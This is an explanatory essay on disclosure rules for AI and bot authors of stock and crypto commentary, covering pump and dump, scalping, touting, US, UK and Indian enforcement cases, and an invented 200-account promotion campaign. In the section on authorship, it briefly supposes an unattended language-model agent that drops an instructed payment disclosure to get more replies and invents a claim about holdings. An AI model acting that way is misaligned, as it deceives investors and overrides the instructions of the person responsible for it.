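# Disclosure rules for automated authors of financial commentary

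## How market posts can manipulate prices, and what an author can be made to disclose

Software now writes much of what small investors read online about stocks and crypto tokens. Some of it is useful or at least harmless, such as automatic digests of company news, and some is promotion meant to make people buy. Disclosure rules for automated authors are the laws and platform policies that could require the people behind these posts to tell readers that a machine wrote the post, that somebody paid for it, that the author owns the asset, or who the author is. No single law covers the subject. Securities law has older rules on paid promotion and investment advice. California, the European Union and China have newer rules on bots and AI-generated content, and the platforms have their own policies.

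An automated author is an account whose posts are wholly or mostly written and published by software. Its operator is the person or firm that runs it and gains from the posts. The enforcement chief of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the main US markets regulator, says its attorneys are watching for frauds that use AI to dupe social media users, as Law360 reported in *The SEC Is Reading Your Corporate AI Disclosures*.

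These frauds are much older than AI. Social media made them easier to commit, since one person can reach a large audience with little effort while posting anonymously or posing as somebody credible. The SEC's *Updated Investor Alert* on stock rumours describes this danger. Language models make the frauds easier still, because the promoter no longer has to write the posts.

### How talk moves a price

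Suppose the sellers of a small company's stock are asking $1.00 for 2,000 shares, $1.05 for the next 2,000 and $1.10 for 2,000 more. An order for 5,000 shares takes all the cheaper shares and 1,000 at $1.10. The buyer has spent $5,200 and raised the quoted price of every share in the company by 10%. In a heavily traded company, the same order would be one of thousands and would barely affect the price.

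This is why manipulators like thinly traded assets, which have few buyers and sellers on an ordinary day. Many such stocks trade "over the counter", away from the exchanges and their listing standards, according to the Nebraska Department of Banking and Finance. The SEC's *Pump and Dump* glossary entry notes that there is also often little public information about very small companies, which makes rumours about them hard to check. Listing on an exchange doesn't offer much protection, though. FINRA, the US brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, reports in *Avoiding Pump-and-Dump Scams* (2025) a growing number of schemes in low-priced stocks on national exchanges.

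The manipulator starts by buying. FINRA describes fraudsters quietly acquiring a large part of a company's public float, the shares available for everyday investors to trade. This gives them shares to sell later and thins the market further, because fewer shares are left for others to trade.

The promoters then publish posts, which may promise an imminent contract or a technical breakthrough, or exaggerate the importance of an old company announcement that touches on a fashionable theme. The posts urge readers to buy now or miss out. Some promoters are more patient and run an "investment club" in an encrypted group chat, where they first recommend well-known stocks, let members make small gains, and only then bring up the obscure company they hold.

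If enough readers buy, the price rises, and the rise attracts buyers who never saw a post. Momentum investors, who buy whatever is already rising, may buy the stock and promote it themselves. Trading programs that scan social media may also buy it. In *The Rise of Social Bots*, Ferrara, Varol and colleagues (2015) warned that such programs cannot check facts, and cited Cynk, a company whose shares the programs bought heavily after bots faked a discussion of it.

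A manipulator has to sell the shares to realize the gain, but a big sale in a thin market pushes the price down as it fills the highest bids and then the lower ones. FINRA says the price can crash in seconds. The manipulator therefore has a reason to keep recommending the stock while selling it. In 2022 the SEC accused Michael Beck, who posted on Twitter as @BigMoneyMike6, of recommending penny stocks that he secretly planned to sell and in some cases was already selling.

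Posts can also manipulate prices by spreading bad news. A trader can profit from the fall by short selling, which means borrowing shares, selling them, and buying them back at a lower price, or by starting a rumour and buying shares once the price has dropped. In *SEC v. Craig*, a case in the SEC's alert, the agency accused a man of using accounts that mimicked real research firms to tweet that one company was under federal investigation and that another had tainted drug-trial results. Investors allegedly lost more than $1.5 million.

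### Pump and dump, scalping and touting

In a pump and dump, someone buys an asset, talks up its price with false or exaggerated claims, then sells to people who believed them. The indictment in *United States v. Constantinescu* (2025) alleges that a group of men with big social media followings did this with stocks, posting misleading price predictions and false accounts of their own trading while secretly selling, for a total profit of $114 million. One defendant pleaded guilty. A trial judge threw out the case against the rest, reasoning that the followers had at most lost useful information. The Fifth Circuit reinstated it in October 2025 because the alleged lies had induced people to part with money.

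The appeals judges agreed with the defendants on one point, that depriving someone of valuable economic information is not, by itself, fraud. Disclosure rules are therefore still useful, because they can create a duty to disclose where fraud law would otherwise require a lie or a misleading half-truth.

Scalping means recommending an asset while secretly planning to trade against the recommendation, and it can be done without making any false claim about the company. In *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Capital Gains Research Bureau* (1963), the U.S. Supreme Court considered an investment adviser who bought shares, recommended them to clients as long-term investments, and sold as soon as the recommendation raised the price. The Court held that this practice operated as a fraud on the clients and that the SEC could compel the adviser to disclose it.

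The best recent example is Andrew Left, who published stock commentary as Citron Research. In June 2026 a Los Angeles jury convicted him of a securities fraud scheme and 12 further counts of securities fraud, and acquitted him on four more. One morning in November 2018, Left took positions in the chip company Nvidia, including call options (contracts that gain value when a stock rises) that expired in three days. With the stock at about $143.64, he then tweeted that Citron was buying Nvidia and expected it to reach $165 before $120. Less than two hours later, with Nvidia between $150 and $151, he sold everything he had bought before the tweet and made at least $960,000, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office in *Founder of Citron Research Found Guilty of Scheming to Manipulate Stock Market*. Nvidia closed at $154 that day and fell to $144 the next. People who bought right after the tweet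 and held through the next day roughly broke even, while those who bought later at higher prices lost money.

Nvidia is a heavily traded stock, so an author with enough followers doesn't need a thin market to move prices. The law firm Fenwick stresses in *Criminal Conviction of Activist Short Seller Andrew Left Signals New Era* that the government's case did not rest on Left's reports being untrue, and that some of the companies he attacked later drew regulators' attention for fraud.

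Touting is promoting a security in return for payment. In the United States it is unlawful if the promoter does not disclose the payment, even if the promoter tells no lies and owns no shares. The payer might be the company itself, a large shareholder, or a broker who wants new customers. IOSCO (2025), the international association of securities regulators, found payments from brokers common among finfluencers, people or accounts that publish investment content to a large social media following. Many earn a commission when a follower signs up through their affiliate link, and they do not always disclose it. IOSCO also cites a FINRA review of more than a thousand social media communications, about 70 percent of which broke the rules in some substantive way. The most frequent fault it listed was failure to mark a paid advertisement.

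The SEC's alert describes a Canadian couple who ran a website called PennyStockChaser and accepted millions of shares from small companies as their fee. They allegedly sold those shares around the time their site published predictions of huge gains, and allegedly did not fully disclose the compensation. A court ordered them and their companies to give up more than $3.7 million and fined the couple $300,000.

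### What each disclosure adds

In a payment disclosure, the author states that someone paid for the promotion of the asset and gives the payer's name and the amount. Readers learn from this that the post exists because a third party wanted it to. The disclosure doesn't cover an author who promotes a stock purely because he owns it, since he has no payer to name.

Readers need a position disclosure, a statement that the author holds the asset or is betting against it. IOSCO treats undisclosed holdings and undisclosed compensation as separate conflicts of interest, and an author can have one without the other. The government alleged both in Left's case, claiming that he made trades at odds with his public statements and had hidden compensation arrangements with hedge funds (Anders, Flodr and Holt, 2026, *DOJ Secures Securities Fraud Verdict Against Short Seller*).

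Position disclosures are limited because they cover what an author holds now, while readers mostly care about what the author will do next. Andrew Left's reports carried a disclaimer that he might trade at any time. Prosecutors replied that he knew he would trade and should have said so, according to Institutional Investor's *After Andrew Left's Conviction, Short Sellers Rewrite the Fine Print*. The judge instructed the jury on half-truths, statements that mislead by what they omit. Left has said he will appeal. Carson Block, who runs the short-selling firm Muddy Waters, thinks the half-truth instruction was a legal error. He argues that the doctrine comes from a case about companies' formal registration statements, and that a commentator owes no such duty to strangers on Twitter. His firm has nonetheless added the words "possibly all" to its warning that it intends to begin buying back a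 substantial majority of its short position once a report is out.

Block may be right about the doctrine. But "will sell this afternoon" is much more useful to a reader than "may sell", and a rule that requires disclosure only of holdings will produce "may sell".

An identity disclosure states which person or firm is responsible for a post or account. It lets readers look up a licence or disciplinary record and tells regulators whom to contact. The tweets in *Craig* worked by using the names of research firms, so disclosing the real author would have made them ineffective, though a truthful statement of holdings might not have. If forty accounts recommend a token and all name the same owner, readers can also tell that the recommendations represent one opinion.

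Automation disclosure is a statement or label telling readers that a machine wrote a post or runs an account. It helps readers weigh testimony. A post in which "a nurse from Ohio" describes putting her savings into a stock is some evidence if the nurse exists. Ferrara and colleagues thought the novel danger of bots was the false impression that many people endorse a claim, whether or not the claim is accurate, and a label partly counters that impression. But it doesn't reveal motive, since an innocent news feed and an account built to unload shares would carry the same label. It also doesn't show which accounts share an owner, so forty labelled bots could have forty owners or one.

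All four disclosures could be complete and honest and the reader would still not know whether the company was any good.

### Three kinds of automated author

A scripted bot follows fixed instructions, such as posting one of thirty prepared sentences about a stock every hour. Early bots were crude. Ferrara and colleagues recount that in 2011 a Texas A&M team set up Twitter accounts that posted only gibberish, reasoning that no human would want to read it. The team found that the accounts attracted many followers, which were themselves bots. Later bots were active at the same hours as people and copied the habits of real users.

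The second kind is a person who publishes text that a language model drafted. The person chooses the stock, reads the draft, perhaps changes a line, and posts it. Such a person is an automated author only in a loose sense, but this way of working is probably common.

An agent that posts unattended is a language model with a goal and control of an account. It decides what to write, when to post and whom to answer, and nobody reads the posts before they appear. In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) describe groups of such agents that coordinate on their own and fabricate consensus. Their subject is politics, but such groups could fabricate consensus about a stock in the same way. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026) uses the word "swarm" only for agents that keep up identities over time, share information and adapt to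 the response they get. It distinguishes them from plain botnets, human-led campaigns that merely use generative AI, and invented personas that people still largely direct.

For the purposes of a disclosure rule, these authors differ in which job the software does. A scripted bot publishes posts automatically, though a human may have written every word. With a drafted post, the software writes the text and a human publishes it. An unattended agent both writes and publishes. A rule about automated accounts will therefore tend to miss the person who publishes a drafted post, and a rule about AI-generated text will tend to miss the scripted bot.

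### An invented operator

Suppose an operator owns 500,000 shares of a thinly traded company, bought at $1 each. The operator runs 200 social media accounts with different names and writing styles. A language model writes and publishes all their posts unattended, and the posts praise the company. No account mentions the operator, the shares, the software or the other 199 accounts.

In version A nobody pays the operator for this. In version B the company pays $20,000.

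Say the price reaches $1.30 and the operator sells half the shares there. The sale brings in $325,000 for stock that cost $250,000.

| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Profit on 250,000 shares sold at $1.30 | $75,000 | $75,000 |
| Payment from the company | $0 | $20,000 |
| Profit in hand | $75,000 | $95,000 |

These figures ignore the cost of running the accounts and assume that 250,000 shares can be sold at a single price, which is generous in a thin market. The operator also still holds 250,000 shares, with a paper gain of another $75,000. If the price drops back to $1, that gain disappears, but the operator keeps the profit from the sale, and the people who bought at $1.30 are down $75,000 between them. The price would have to fall to 70 cents before the loss on the remaining shares wiped out the profit from the sale.

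This is a pump and dump if the praise in the posts is false or exaggerated. If every word is accurate, the operator is still scalping, because he or she is using the accounts to recommend a stock while secretly planning to sell it. Version B also involves touting.

A fully candid post in version B would disclose that software wrote it and that the company paid $20,000 for the campaign. It would also name the person responsible and disclose that this person holds 500,000 shares, plans to sell half of them at $1.30, and runs 199 other accounts that post equally enthusiastic commentary. In version A there is no payment to disclose, and the operator still makes $75,000.

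## The United States rule on paid stock promotion

In version B of the invented example, the company pays the operator $20,000 to praise its stock. That payment brings the operator under Section 17(b) of the Securities Act of 1933, the main US rule on payment disclosure. Congress aimed the rule at tipster sheets and at paid newspaper articles presented as unbiased opinion. It applies to almost every kind of publication, but only when the payment comes from one of a few kinds of payer.

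### The elements of Section 17(b)

Anyone who publishes a communication describing a security in return for money or anything else of value from an issuer, underwriter or dealer must fully disclose the payment and its amount.

Publication is the easiest element to prove. The statute's list of newspapers, letters and investment services ends with the catch-all "communication", which covers a tweet. The author doesn't have to be offering the security for sale. Hamilton & Associates Law Group, a Florida securities law firm, describes an SEC order against Goldman Small Cap Research and its owner over 29 promotional tweets. Each tweet gave a company's ticker symbol and said something positive about its business or stock. The tweets didn't disclose that the companies had paid $39,931 for them, just under $1,400 a tweet.

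The rule applies only to descriptions of securities, which matters for crypto. In February 2025, SEC staff said that typical memecoins, tokens whose appeal comes from jokes and online trends, are not securities. Someone paid to promote one therefore has no duty under Section 17(b), although advertising and fraud law may still apply. The rule does cover securities that the Act exempts from registration, according to the text of the code on PolicyRisk.

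The rule's main limit is that it covers only payments from an issuer, underwriter or dealer. An issuer is the company or project behind the security. An underwriter buys securities from the issuer in order to resell them, as many financiers of penny-stock companies do. The Act's definition of a dealer includes brokers. But a shareholder who bought on the open market and now pays for promotion is not clearly any of these. In a 2017 brief, SEC lawyers accepted that the duty concerns payments from "one of these three sources", while disputing a 2013 Florida ruling against the agency, *SEC v. Recycle Tech*. The rule covers indirect payments, and promised fees as well as those already received.

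The author must then disclose the receipt and amount of the payment. SEC officials usually add the source. The statute doesn't list the source separately, but it is hard to see how anyone could fully disclose a payment from an issuer without mentioning the issuer.

In a civil case under Section 17(b), the SEC has to prove only that the promoter took the money, published the post and left out the disclosure, because the section does not mention a scheme or an intent to defraud. A promoter is liable even if they forgot to disclose the payment or sincerely liked the stock. Criminal cases are harder, because prosecutors must prove that the violation was wilful.

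### Why "#ad" was not enough

On 13 June 2021, Kim Kardashian posted about EMAX, a crypto token, to about 225 million Instagram followers. EthereumMax, which was selling the token, had paid her $250,000 through an intermediary. Her post linked to a website with instructions for buying the token and carried "#AD" at the bottom, according to Hamilton & Associates Law Group's *SEC Charges Kim Kardashian with Violating Section 17(b)*.

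The hashtag failed because it did not state the amount paid, according to Winston & Strawn's *SEC Fines Kim Kardashian for Promoting Digital Asset on Instagram*. Davis+Gilbert's *SEC Penalizes Kim Kardashian Over 1 Million for Paid Crypto Post* (2022) contrasts Section 17(b) with the better-known requirement of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, for paid social media posts. The FTC wants people to be able to recognize an advertisement. Section 17(b) also requires disclosure of the amount, which gives readers some idea of how much their purchases were worth to the seller.

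The SEC (2022) announced that Kardashian had settled for $1.26 million without admitting or denying its findings. She gave up her $250,000 fee, paid about $10,000 in interest and a $1 million penalty, and agreed not to promote crypto securities for three years. The case depended on the SEC's finding that EMAX was a security, and because she settled, no court tested that finding in her case.

A compliant post in version B would have to include a statement such as "the company paid $20,000 for this campaign". The duty applies to each communication, so posts from all 200 accounts would need that sentence. Readers who saw it under the names of several apparently unconnected people would immediately recognize that the posts were part of one paid campaign. If the operator of this kind of campaign complied, payment disclosure would give readers much of the information that identity disclosure would.

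### What the SEC and FINRA have done about paid promotion

In April 2017 the SEC announced actions against 27 people and firms over bullish articles on investment websites. Companies had paid for the articles, often through promotion firms, and readers took them for independent analysis. More than 250 of the articles falsely stated that the company discussed had not paid the writer. One writer used his own name and at least nine pseudonyms, including an invented fund manager with almost 20 years of experience. Seventeen of the 27 settled at the time, for between about $2,200 and nearly $3 million.

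Those promoters had to find writers and pay them, and the payments left evidence. A promoter can now use a language model to invent nine analysts for almost nothing. This also weakens Section 17(b) itself, because if a company runs its own automated accounts, there may be no outside author who received anything for describing the stock. The company pays for software, which is not clearly consideration for promoting the stock. Pretending to be nine independent analysts might still be fraud, but the SEC would have to prove that it was.

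In March 2023 the SEC charged eight celebrities, including Lindsay Lohan, Jake Paul and the singer Akon, with promoting the tokens TRX and BTT without disclosing that they were paid. The crypto entrepreneur Justin Sun controlled the two businesses behind the tokens, Tron and BitTorrent. Six of the eight settled for a total of more than $400,000. A month earlier, the former basketball player Paul Pierce had agreed to pay $1.4 million over his promotion of EMAX, the token in Kardashian's case. He had been paid in tokens, and the SEC also accused him of posting a screenshot of an account with far larger holdings than his own.

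Regulators have also penalised the firms that pay for promotion. The SEC fined Fundrise Advisors, an investment adviser, $250,000 for paying more than 200 influencers and newsletter publishers to bring in clients without ensuring that they made the required disclosures. The SEC brought that case under a rule on advisers' paid solicitors instead of Section 17(b). In March 2024 FINRA fined the broker M1 Finance $850,000 over a programme that paid about 1,700 financial influencers and brought in more than 39,000 funded accounts. M1 neither reviewed the influencers' posts before publication nor kept proper records of them, and some posts made exaggerated or misleading claims. FINRA treated the posts as M1's own communications, so it could act against the firm without pursuing each influencer.

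Undisclosed touting can also be a crime. Advisor.ca's *SEC sanctions Canadian for role in touting scheme* reports on promotions of Hightimes and Cloudastructure, two companies raising money from the public. The SEC alleged that investors took paid recommendations for objective ones. One participant, Lopez, gave up $200,000 plus interest and paid a $115,231 penalty. Another, Mikula, pleaded guilty to touting for undisclosed compensation and to conspiracy.

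Such sums may not deter a promoter who thinks the SEC is unlikely to catch him. Suppose he puts the chance at one in five. On Lopez's terms, he would have to repay the fee plus another 58% of it if caught, so his expected cost would be about 32 cents per dollar of fee, and promoting the stock would still be profitable. Kardashian repaid her fee and paid another four times that amount. On those terms, he would roughly break even. This calculation leaves out interest, legal bills and reputation, which matter far more to Kardashian than to someone running an anonymous account.

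### Promoters who own the stock

The SEC has relied heavily on fraud and manipulation rules in its 2025 and 2026 promotion cases. In September 2025 a New York jury found Steven Gallagher, who posted on Twitter as "Alexander Delarge", liable for fraud involving all 31 stocks at issue (Bloomberg Government, *Penny Stock Promoter ‘Alexander Delarge’ Liable to SEC for Fraud*, 2025). A judge has since denied a new trial to a penny-stock trader, apparently Gallagher, who was found liable for a $2.5 million scalping scheme (Law360, *Penny Stock Trader Loses Bid For New 'Scalping' Trial*).

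In January 2026 the SEC sued the investment fund RB Capital, its owners and the former chief executive of Solar Integrated Roofing. The fund allegedly promoted Solar's stock on Twitter while secretly selling more than a billion shares. InvestmentNews' *SEC accuses California fund of running $26 million pump-and-dump scheme* (2026) puts the scheme at $26 million. The SEC brought the case under its general fraud provisions, and federal prosecutors filed criminal charges against the fund and its owners the same day. In a smaller but similar case, a court ordered Michael Forster in July 2026 to give up $144,320, his profit from selling a stock that he allegedly controlled and promoted to small investors (SEC's *Michael J. Forster*).

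Section 17(b) is little use against people like these, who make their money from the buyers and don't need anyone to pay them for promotion. The rule also applies to the person who is paid to publish, not the person who pays, so someone who secretly buys publicity is at most an accomplice. Brian Keasberry ran companies that made payments for an online campaign that hid its backers' sales of the stock. The SEC charged him with fraud and registration violations, and he gave up $37,500 plus interest and paid a penalty of the same size (SEC's *Brian Keasberry*).

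Fraud requires more proof than a violation of Section 17(b). The SEC's main anti-fraud provision, Section 10(b) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, requires intentional or reckless deception. SEC's *George John Drazenovic* describes a complaint in which the agency had to allege that Drazenovic, whom two penny-stock rings paid for his work, recklessly disregarded what the rings were doing. Under Section 17(b), a hidden payment from a covered payer would have been enough.

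Commentators who stay silent about their own holdings are harder to hold liable. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court held that a pure omission cannot support a misstatement claim under Rule 10b-5, the SEC rule that implements Section 10(b). The omission must make something the speaker did say misleading. The *Capital Gains* decision on scalping doesn't by itself require other commentators to disclose their holdings, because it concerned an investment adviser, who owes clients a special duty. Some courts have gone further. In *Zweig v. Hearst* (1979), a newspaper columnist bought 5,000 shares from a company at a discount, praised the company in print, and sold 2,000 of them at a profit the next day. A federal appeals court held that he should have disclosed this to his readers.

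In version A, then, the operator's silence about the 500,000 shares might not be fraud on its own if every sentence about the company is accurate. A prosecutor would do better to start with the 200 accounts, because the operator uses them to make one seller look like a crowd of independent enthusiasts, which is deceptive even if the company is good.

### The Atlas Trading prosecution

*United States v. Constantinescu* is the most important test of whether fraud law covers unpaid promoters who own the asset they promote. The case is often named after Atlas Trading, a forum on the chat platform Discord with more than 250,000 members. Its founders included Edward Constantinescu, who posted as @MrZackMorris, and Perry "PJ" Matlock. Together, the defendants had nearly two million followers, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Fraud Enforcement at Stake in Influencers’ Pump-and-Dump Appeal*.

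The men allegedly lied mostly about their own trading, so a truthful disclosure of their positions would have contradicted what they said. Bloomberg Tax calls the case atypical because traditional pump-and-dump schemes generally involve company insiders or other kinds of misrepresentation.

The Fifth Circuit reinstated the case and rejected an argument that would have protected nearly every stock promoter. The defendants said they had meant to make money, not to harm anyone, and their followers did receive shares worth the market price at the time. The judges answered that obtaining someone's money through a material lie is fraud even if the victim doesn't end up poorer. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Quinn Emanuel Discusses Fifth Circuit Decision Reinstating Securities Fraud Indictment* considers the ruling less clear-cut, because courts still need a way to determine what the "object" of an alleged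 scheme was.

Matlock denies the charges. He argues in *Case Status*, a page on his website, that fraud requires a false statement about the company or the security, and that the indictment quotes only trader talk such as "holding", "adding" and "$10+ IMO". In his view, an author's plans to sell are information about the author and do not change the security. He says the government conceded at the appeal hearing that someone who loudly calls a stock "worth a ton" and then sells would not face a felony charge.

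Part of this is right. The appeals court had to assume that the allegations were true, and no jury has decided whether anyone lied. "$10+ IMO" also looks much more like opinion than fact. But "holding" is a factual claim, and it is false if the author has sold. Buyers also may care about more than the company. Someone deciding whether to follow a famous trader into an obscure stock would want to know that he is selling. The defendants also conceded on appeal that the indictment adequately alleges deception, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that it identifies nothing false.

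Andrew Left's conviction gives prosecutors some support. Bloomberg Government's *Andrew Left Conviction Is a Social Media Securities Fraud Signal* (2026) calls it the first criminal trial conviction on the government's theory of social media securities fraud. The evidence included Left's statement on CNBC that he had covered only a "small size" of a short position, when he had closed most of it earlier that day, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office. The planned appeal could still narrow the theory.

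The Atlas case has moved slowly. Prosecutors unsealed the indictment in December 2022 and replaced it in February 2023. Daniel Knight pleaded guilty that March, according to the Department of Justice's *United States v. Edward Constantinescu et al*. After the reversal in October 2025, the original judge stepped aside, and the case went to Judge Alfred Bennett in the Southern District of Texas. In April 2026, 40 months after the charges, it was still pending there with no trial date, Matlock reports. Kardashian's case took under 16 months from the Instagram post to the settlement, but she chose not to fight and had far less to dispute.

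### Publishers and free speech

Many stock commentators fall outside the law on investment advisers. The Investment Advisers Act of 1940 excludes the publisher of a "bona fide" newspaper or financial publication "of general and regular circulation". Christopher Lowe went on selling investment newsletters after the SEC revoked his registration as an adviser over several criminal convictions. In *Lowe v. SEC* (1985) the Supreme Court ruled that the exclusion covered him because, it found, the newsletters gave every subscriber the same impersonal advice, contained disinterested commentary, and were not timed to particular market events.

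An automated newsletter that sends the same analysis to everyone each Monday fits that description fairly well. A chatbot that asks a follower about her savings and then recommends a stock does not, because the advice is personal. Accounts that become active whenever their operator wants to sell are neither disinterested nor regular. Losing the exclusion doesn't make their operator an adviser, though, because the Act's definition covers only those in the business of giving advice for compensation, and in version A nobody pays for the advice.

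*Lowe* gives no protection against Section 17(b), which mentions newspapers by name. In *SEC v. Wall Street Publishing Institute* (1988), a federal appeals court in Washington considered the objection that requiring disclosure lets the government tell the press what to print. The defendant published a magazine with flattering profiles of companies. The SEC alleged that the companies or their publicists had supplied many of the articles, and that featured companies bought advertising and reprints in return. The trial judge sided with the publisher, but the appeals court reversed, holding that the government may require disclosure of payment for such articles. It reasoned that communication about securities is closely tied to a market the government already regulates, so the government has more room to compel disclosure there than in ordinary journalism.

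The magazine could still print whatever it liked about the companies. That helps the case for payment disclosure, and would probably help the case for requiring authors to disclose their positions, since both rules concern the author's financial interest. A law requiring a bot to disclose that it is a bot needs a different answer to the free speech objection, because an unpaid bot with no holdings has no financial interest to disclose.

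### Who is the author when software writes?

Section 17(b) applies to "any person". The Securities Act, part of the U.S. Code (2022), defines the term to include individuals, companies, partnerships, trusts and governments, among others, but does not list software. The SEC cannot fine a language model, and a court would naturally identify the operator as the person who published a tout.

Responsibility is easy to assign for a scripted bot, because the operator took the money, chose the sentences and set the schedule. A person who publishes a drafted post is in the same position as any other author, regardless of who or what wrote the draft. The unattended agent is a harder case. The operator in version B might instruct the agent to include the payment disclosure, and the agent might drop it from a third of the posts because posts without it get more replies. Even if the operator never saw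 those posts, that would probably be no excuse in a civil case under Section 17(b), since the rule doesn't depend on intent and the operator was paid for a campaign that he or she started. The lack of an intent requirement makes the statute fairly well suited to automated publishers, although it was written for human ones.

Fraud law suits automated authors less well. Suppose an agent invents the claim "I'm still holding every share" while its operator, who may not know about the claim, is selling. In *Janus Capital Group v. First Derivative Traders* (2011), the Supreme Court held that the maker of a statement is the person with ultimate authority over its content and over whether to communicate it. An operator who can edit the agent's instructions, delete its posts or shut it down seems to have that authority, but a defence lawyer would argue that nobody exercised it over this sentence.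 The SEC would still have to show intent or recklessness. Recklessness seems the better argument, because an operator who uses a persuasive agent to promote a stock, sells into the demand and never reads the posts has ignored a fairly obvious danger. Closer supervision makes the operator's knowledge easier to prove, which creates a perverse incentive to supervise less.

### Regulated firms

FINRA's Rule 2210 requires brokers' communications to be fair and balanced and prohibits false, exaggerated or promissory claims. If a written message goes to more than 25 retail investors within 30 days, a qualified supervisor must generally approve it before first use. Posts in interactive online forums are exempt from prior approval, but the firm must still supervise them. Firms must also keep records of their business communications.

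FINRA has said that these rules apply equally when a firm uses generative AI, and that a firm is responsible for its communications whether a person or a machine produced them. A chatbot's messages can count as correspondence or as retail communications, depending on how many people receive them. A broker could therefore let a model draft a market commentary for a supervisor to approve. An agent that publishes commentary unattended would be much harder to reconcile with prior approval. In its 2026 oversight report, FINRA warned about AI agents that act without human validation.

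The SEC's marketing rule for investment advisers is more specific. An adviser who pays for an endorsement must generally ensure that the audience learns, clearly and prominently, that the endorser was compensated, whether the endorser is a client, and what material conflicts of interest exist. The rule also forbids untrue statements of material fact, so an adviser could not use a language model to write a testimonial from a client who doesn't exist.

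Under both rules, a broker can publish AI-written commentary without disclosing that software wrote it, provided the commentary is accurate and balanced and the firm has supervised it. An anonymous operator with 200 accounts has no licence to lose and no supervisor, and keeps no records for an examiner to read.

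## Finfluencer rules in Britain, India and Canada

The US rule on paid promotion lets anybody praise a stock, provided they disclose certain payments. In Britain, India and Canada, people who promote or recommend investments as a business generally need a licence, or the approval of somebody who has one, although each country allows some unlicensed commentary. To enforce a licensing rule, the regulator only has to show that the author needed permission and didn't have it, not that the post was false, that a company paid for it or that the author was secretly selling.

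### Britain's ban on unapproved promotions

Section 21 of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 prohibits anyone acting in the course of business from communicating an invitation or inducement to engage in investment activity. The ban doesn't apply to authorised persons, usually firms licensed by the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), Britain's main markets regulator, or to content they have approved. The Treasury has exempted some other communications, including much ordinary journalism. Breaking the ban is a crime punishable by up to two years in prison and an unlimited fine, according to Osborne Clarke's *UK Financial Conduct Authority pushes through with landmark prosecution of 'finfluencers'*.

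The Act defines "communicate" to include causing a communication to be made, so an operator who sets up software to publish promotions is responsible for them, even if no person posts them. The Act also covers posts from abroad if they are capable of having an effect in the United Kingdom. Parliament added cryptoassets to the Act's definition of an investment in 2023, so someone paid to promote a memecoin can commit a crime in Britain even though they have no duty under the US touting law.

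The phrase "in the course of business" has no special legal definition. In the FCA's view, it requires a commercial interest, which can be indirect (FCA's *PERG 8.5 In the course of business*). The operator in version A of the invented example has such an interest because they want to sell shares to the readers. Section 21 therefore probably covers version A, although Section 17(b) does not.

Since 7 February 2024, an authorised firm has generally needed specific permission from the FCA before it can approve other people's promotions. The FCA's *Applying to approve financial promotions for unauthorised persons* says applicants must demonstrate expertise in the kind of investment concerned, so a consumer-credit firm would not usually get permission to approve promotions of shares. Applicants must also show that they can monitor a promotion after approving it and withdraw approval if something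 goes wrong.

This system could accommodate a scripted bot fairly easily, since an approver could read its thirty prepared sentences in a few minutes. An unattended agent is as hard to reconcile with this approval as with FINRA's, because the approver would be vouching for posts that nobody had read. *FG24/1* (2024), the FCA's guidance on social media, describes the FCA's promotion rules as technology neutral. Whether a post needs approval depends on what it promotes and why, and the same test applies whether a human or a machine wrote it.

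### Prosecutions and takedowns in Britain

In May 2024 the FCA announced charges against nine people over the Instagram account @holly_fxtrends. It alleged that Emmanuel Nwanze and Holly Thompson had used the account between 2018 and 2021 to give advice on contracts for difference, which are bets on the movement of a price, often made with borrowed money. The FCA has said 80% of customers lose money on these contracts. The other seven defendants were reality television performers who had promoted the scheme.

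All seven performers pleaded guilty well before the February and March 2027 trial dates given in Lewis Silkin's *FCA cracks down on illegal finfluencers* (2024). In February 2026, Southwark Crown Court fined five of them a total of £7,082 and gave the other two discharges. The largest fine, £3,750, went to Lauren Goodger. The court also ordered the seven to pay about £14,400 in costs. The FCA's *Influencers fined for issuing unauthorised financial promotions* puts their combined Instagram following at 4.5 million, so the fines came to roughly a sixth of a penny per follower. Lewis Silkin, a law firm, called the fines surprisingly small.

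The FCA's two operations against finfluencers had cost it almost £250,000 by July 2026, and one person in the first case was still awaiting trial (Professional Adviser's *Cost of FCA action over illegal finfluencer promotions hits almost £250,000* (2026)). By then the FCA had spent about £35 for every £1 of fines. It can't take many promoters to court at that cost.

The FCA has continued to bring cases. Three more finfluencers, Charles Hunter, Kayan Kalipha and Luke Desmaris, pleaded not guilty to charges announced by the FCA (2025). In November 2026, courts sentenced the reality television performer Aaron Chalmers and the finfluencer Jason Agbodza for promoting an unauthorised currency-trading scheme (Professional Adviser, *Geordie Shore star and finfluencer sentenced for promoting high-risk investments*, 2026). Chalmers had promoted it to more than two million followers. He was fined £3,072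 (Coleman, *Aaron Chalmers Fined £3,072 for Illegal FX Promotion*, 2026).

Getting a post taken down takes fewer resources than prosecuting its author. In a week of action with regulators from other countries that began on 20 April 2026, the FCA (2026) asked platforms to remove 120 accounts. It found 1,267 illegal financial adverts in those accounts, which had reached at least 2.3 million UK accounts on Meta's platforms alone. The FCA did not report how many accounts the platforms removed.

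About 66% of the adverts came from firms or people already on the FCA's public Warning List. These advertisers had continued to advertise on platforms whose own policies allow UK financial adverts only if an authorised firm places or approves them.

The FCA is much more effective with licensed firms. In 2024 its interventions led firms to amend or withdraw 19,766 promotions, nearly twice as many as in 2023, though almost half of the 2024 total came from claims management companies, which handle compensation claims (FCA). Licensed firms have more reason to comply because they can lose their business if they ignore the FCA, while someone running an unlicensed account risks, at worst, losing the account.

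### Registration in India

India's markets regulator, the Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI), has no legal category for finfluencers and regulates them according to what they do. A person may teach general financial concepts without registering, but recommending securities or making claims about their returns can require registration as an investment adviser or research analyst. *Clicks and Credibility 2.0* (Kapur, Sharma et al., 2026), a report for the investment professionals' association CFA Institute, describes a persistent grey area, because many finfluencers call their content educational while earning money from promotion.

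SEBI has responded partly by restricting how finfluencers earn money. Its registered firms, such as brokers, may not associate with unregistered finfluencers who give advice or make performance claims. Association includes referrals, marketing and any other business relationship involving securities. This restriction is sensible because brokers' commissions are a common source of finfluencer income, but it does not address operators who profit by selling shares to readers.

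SEBI also restricts unregistered educators' use of real-time market data, because a lesson about a stock's current movements is hard to distinguish from a tip. It requires registered firms to display their registration details on their social media profiles and content, which is a form of identity disclosure.

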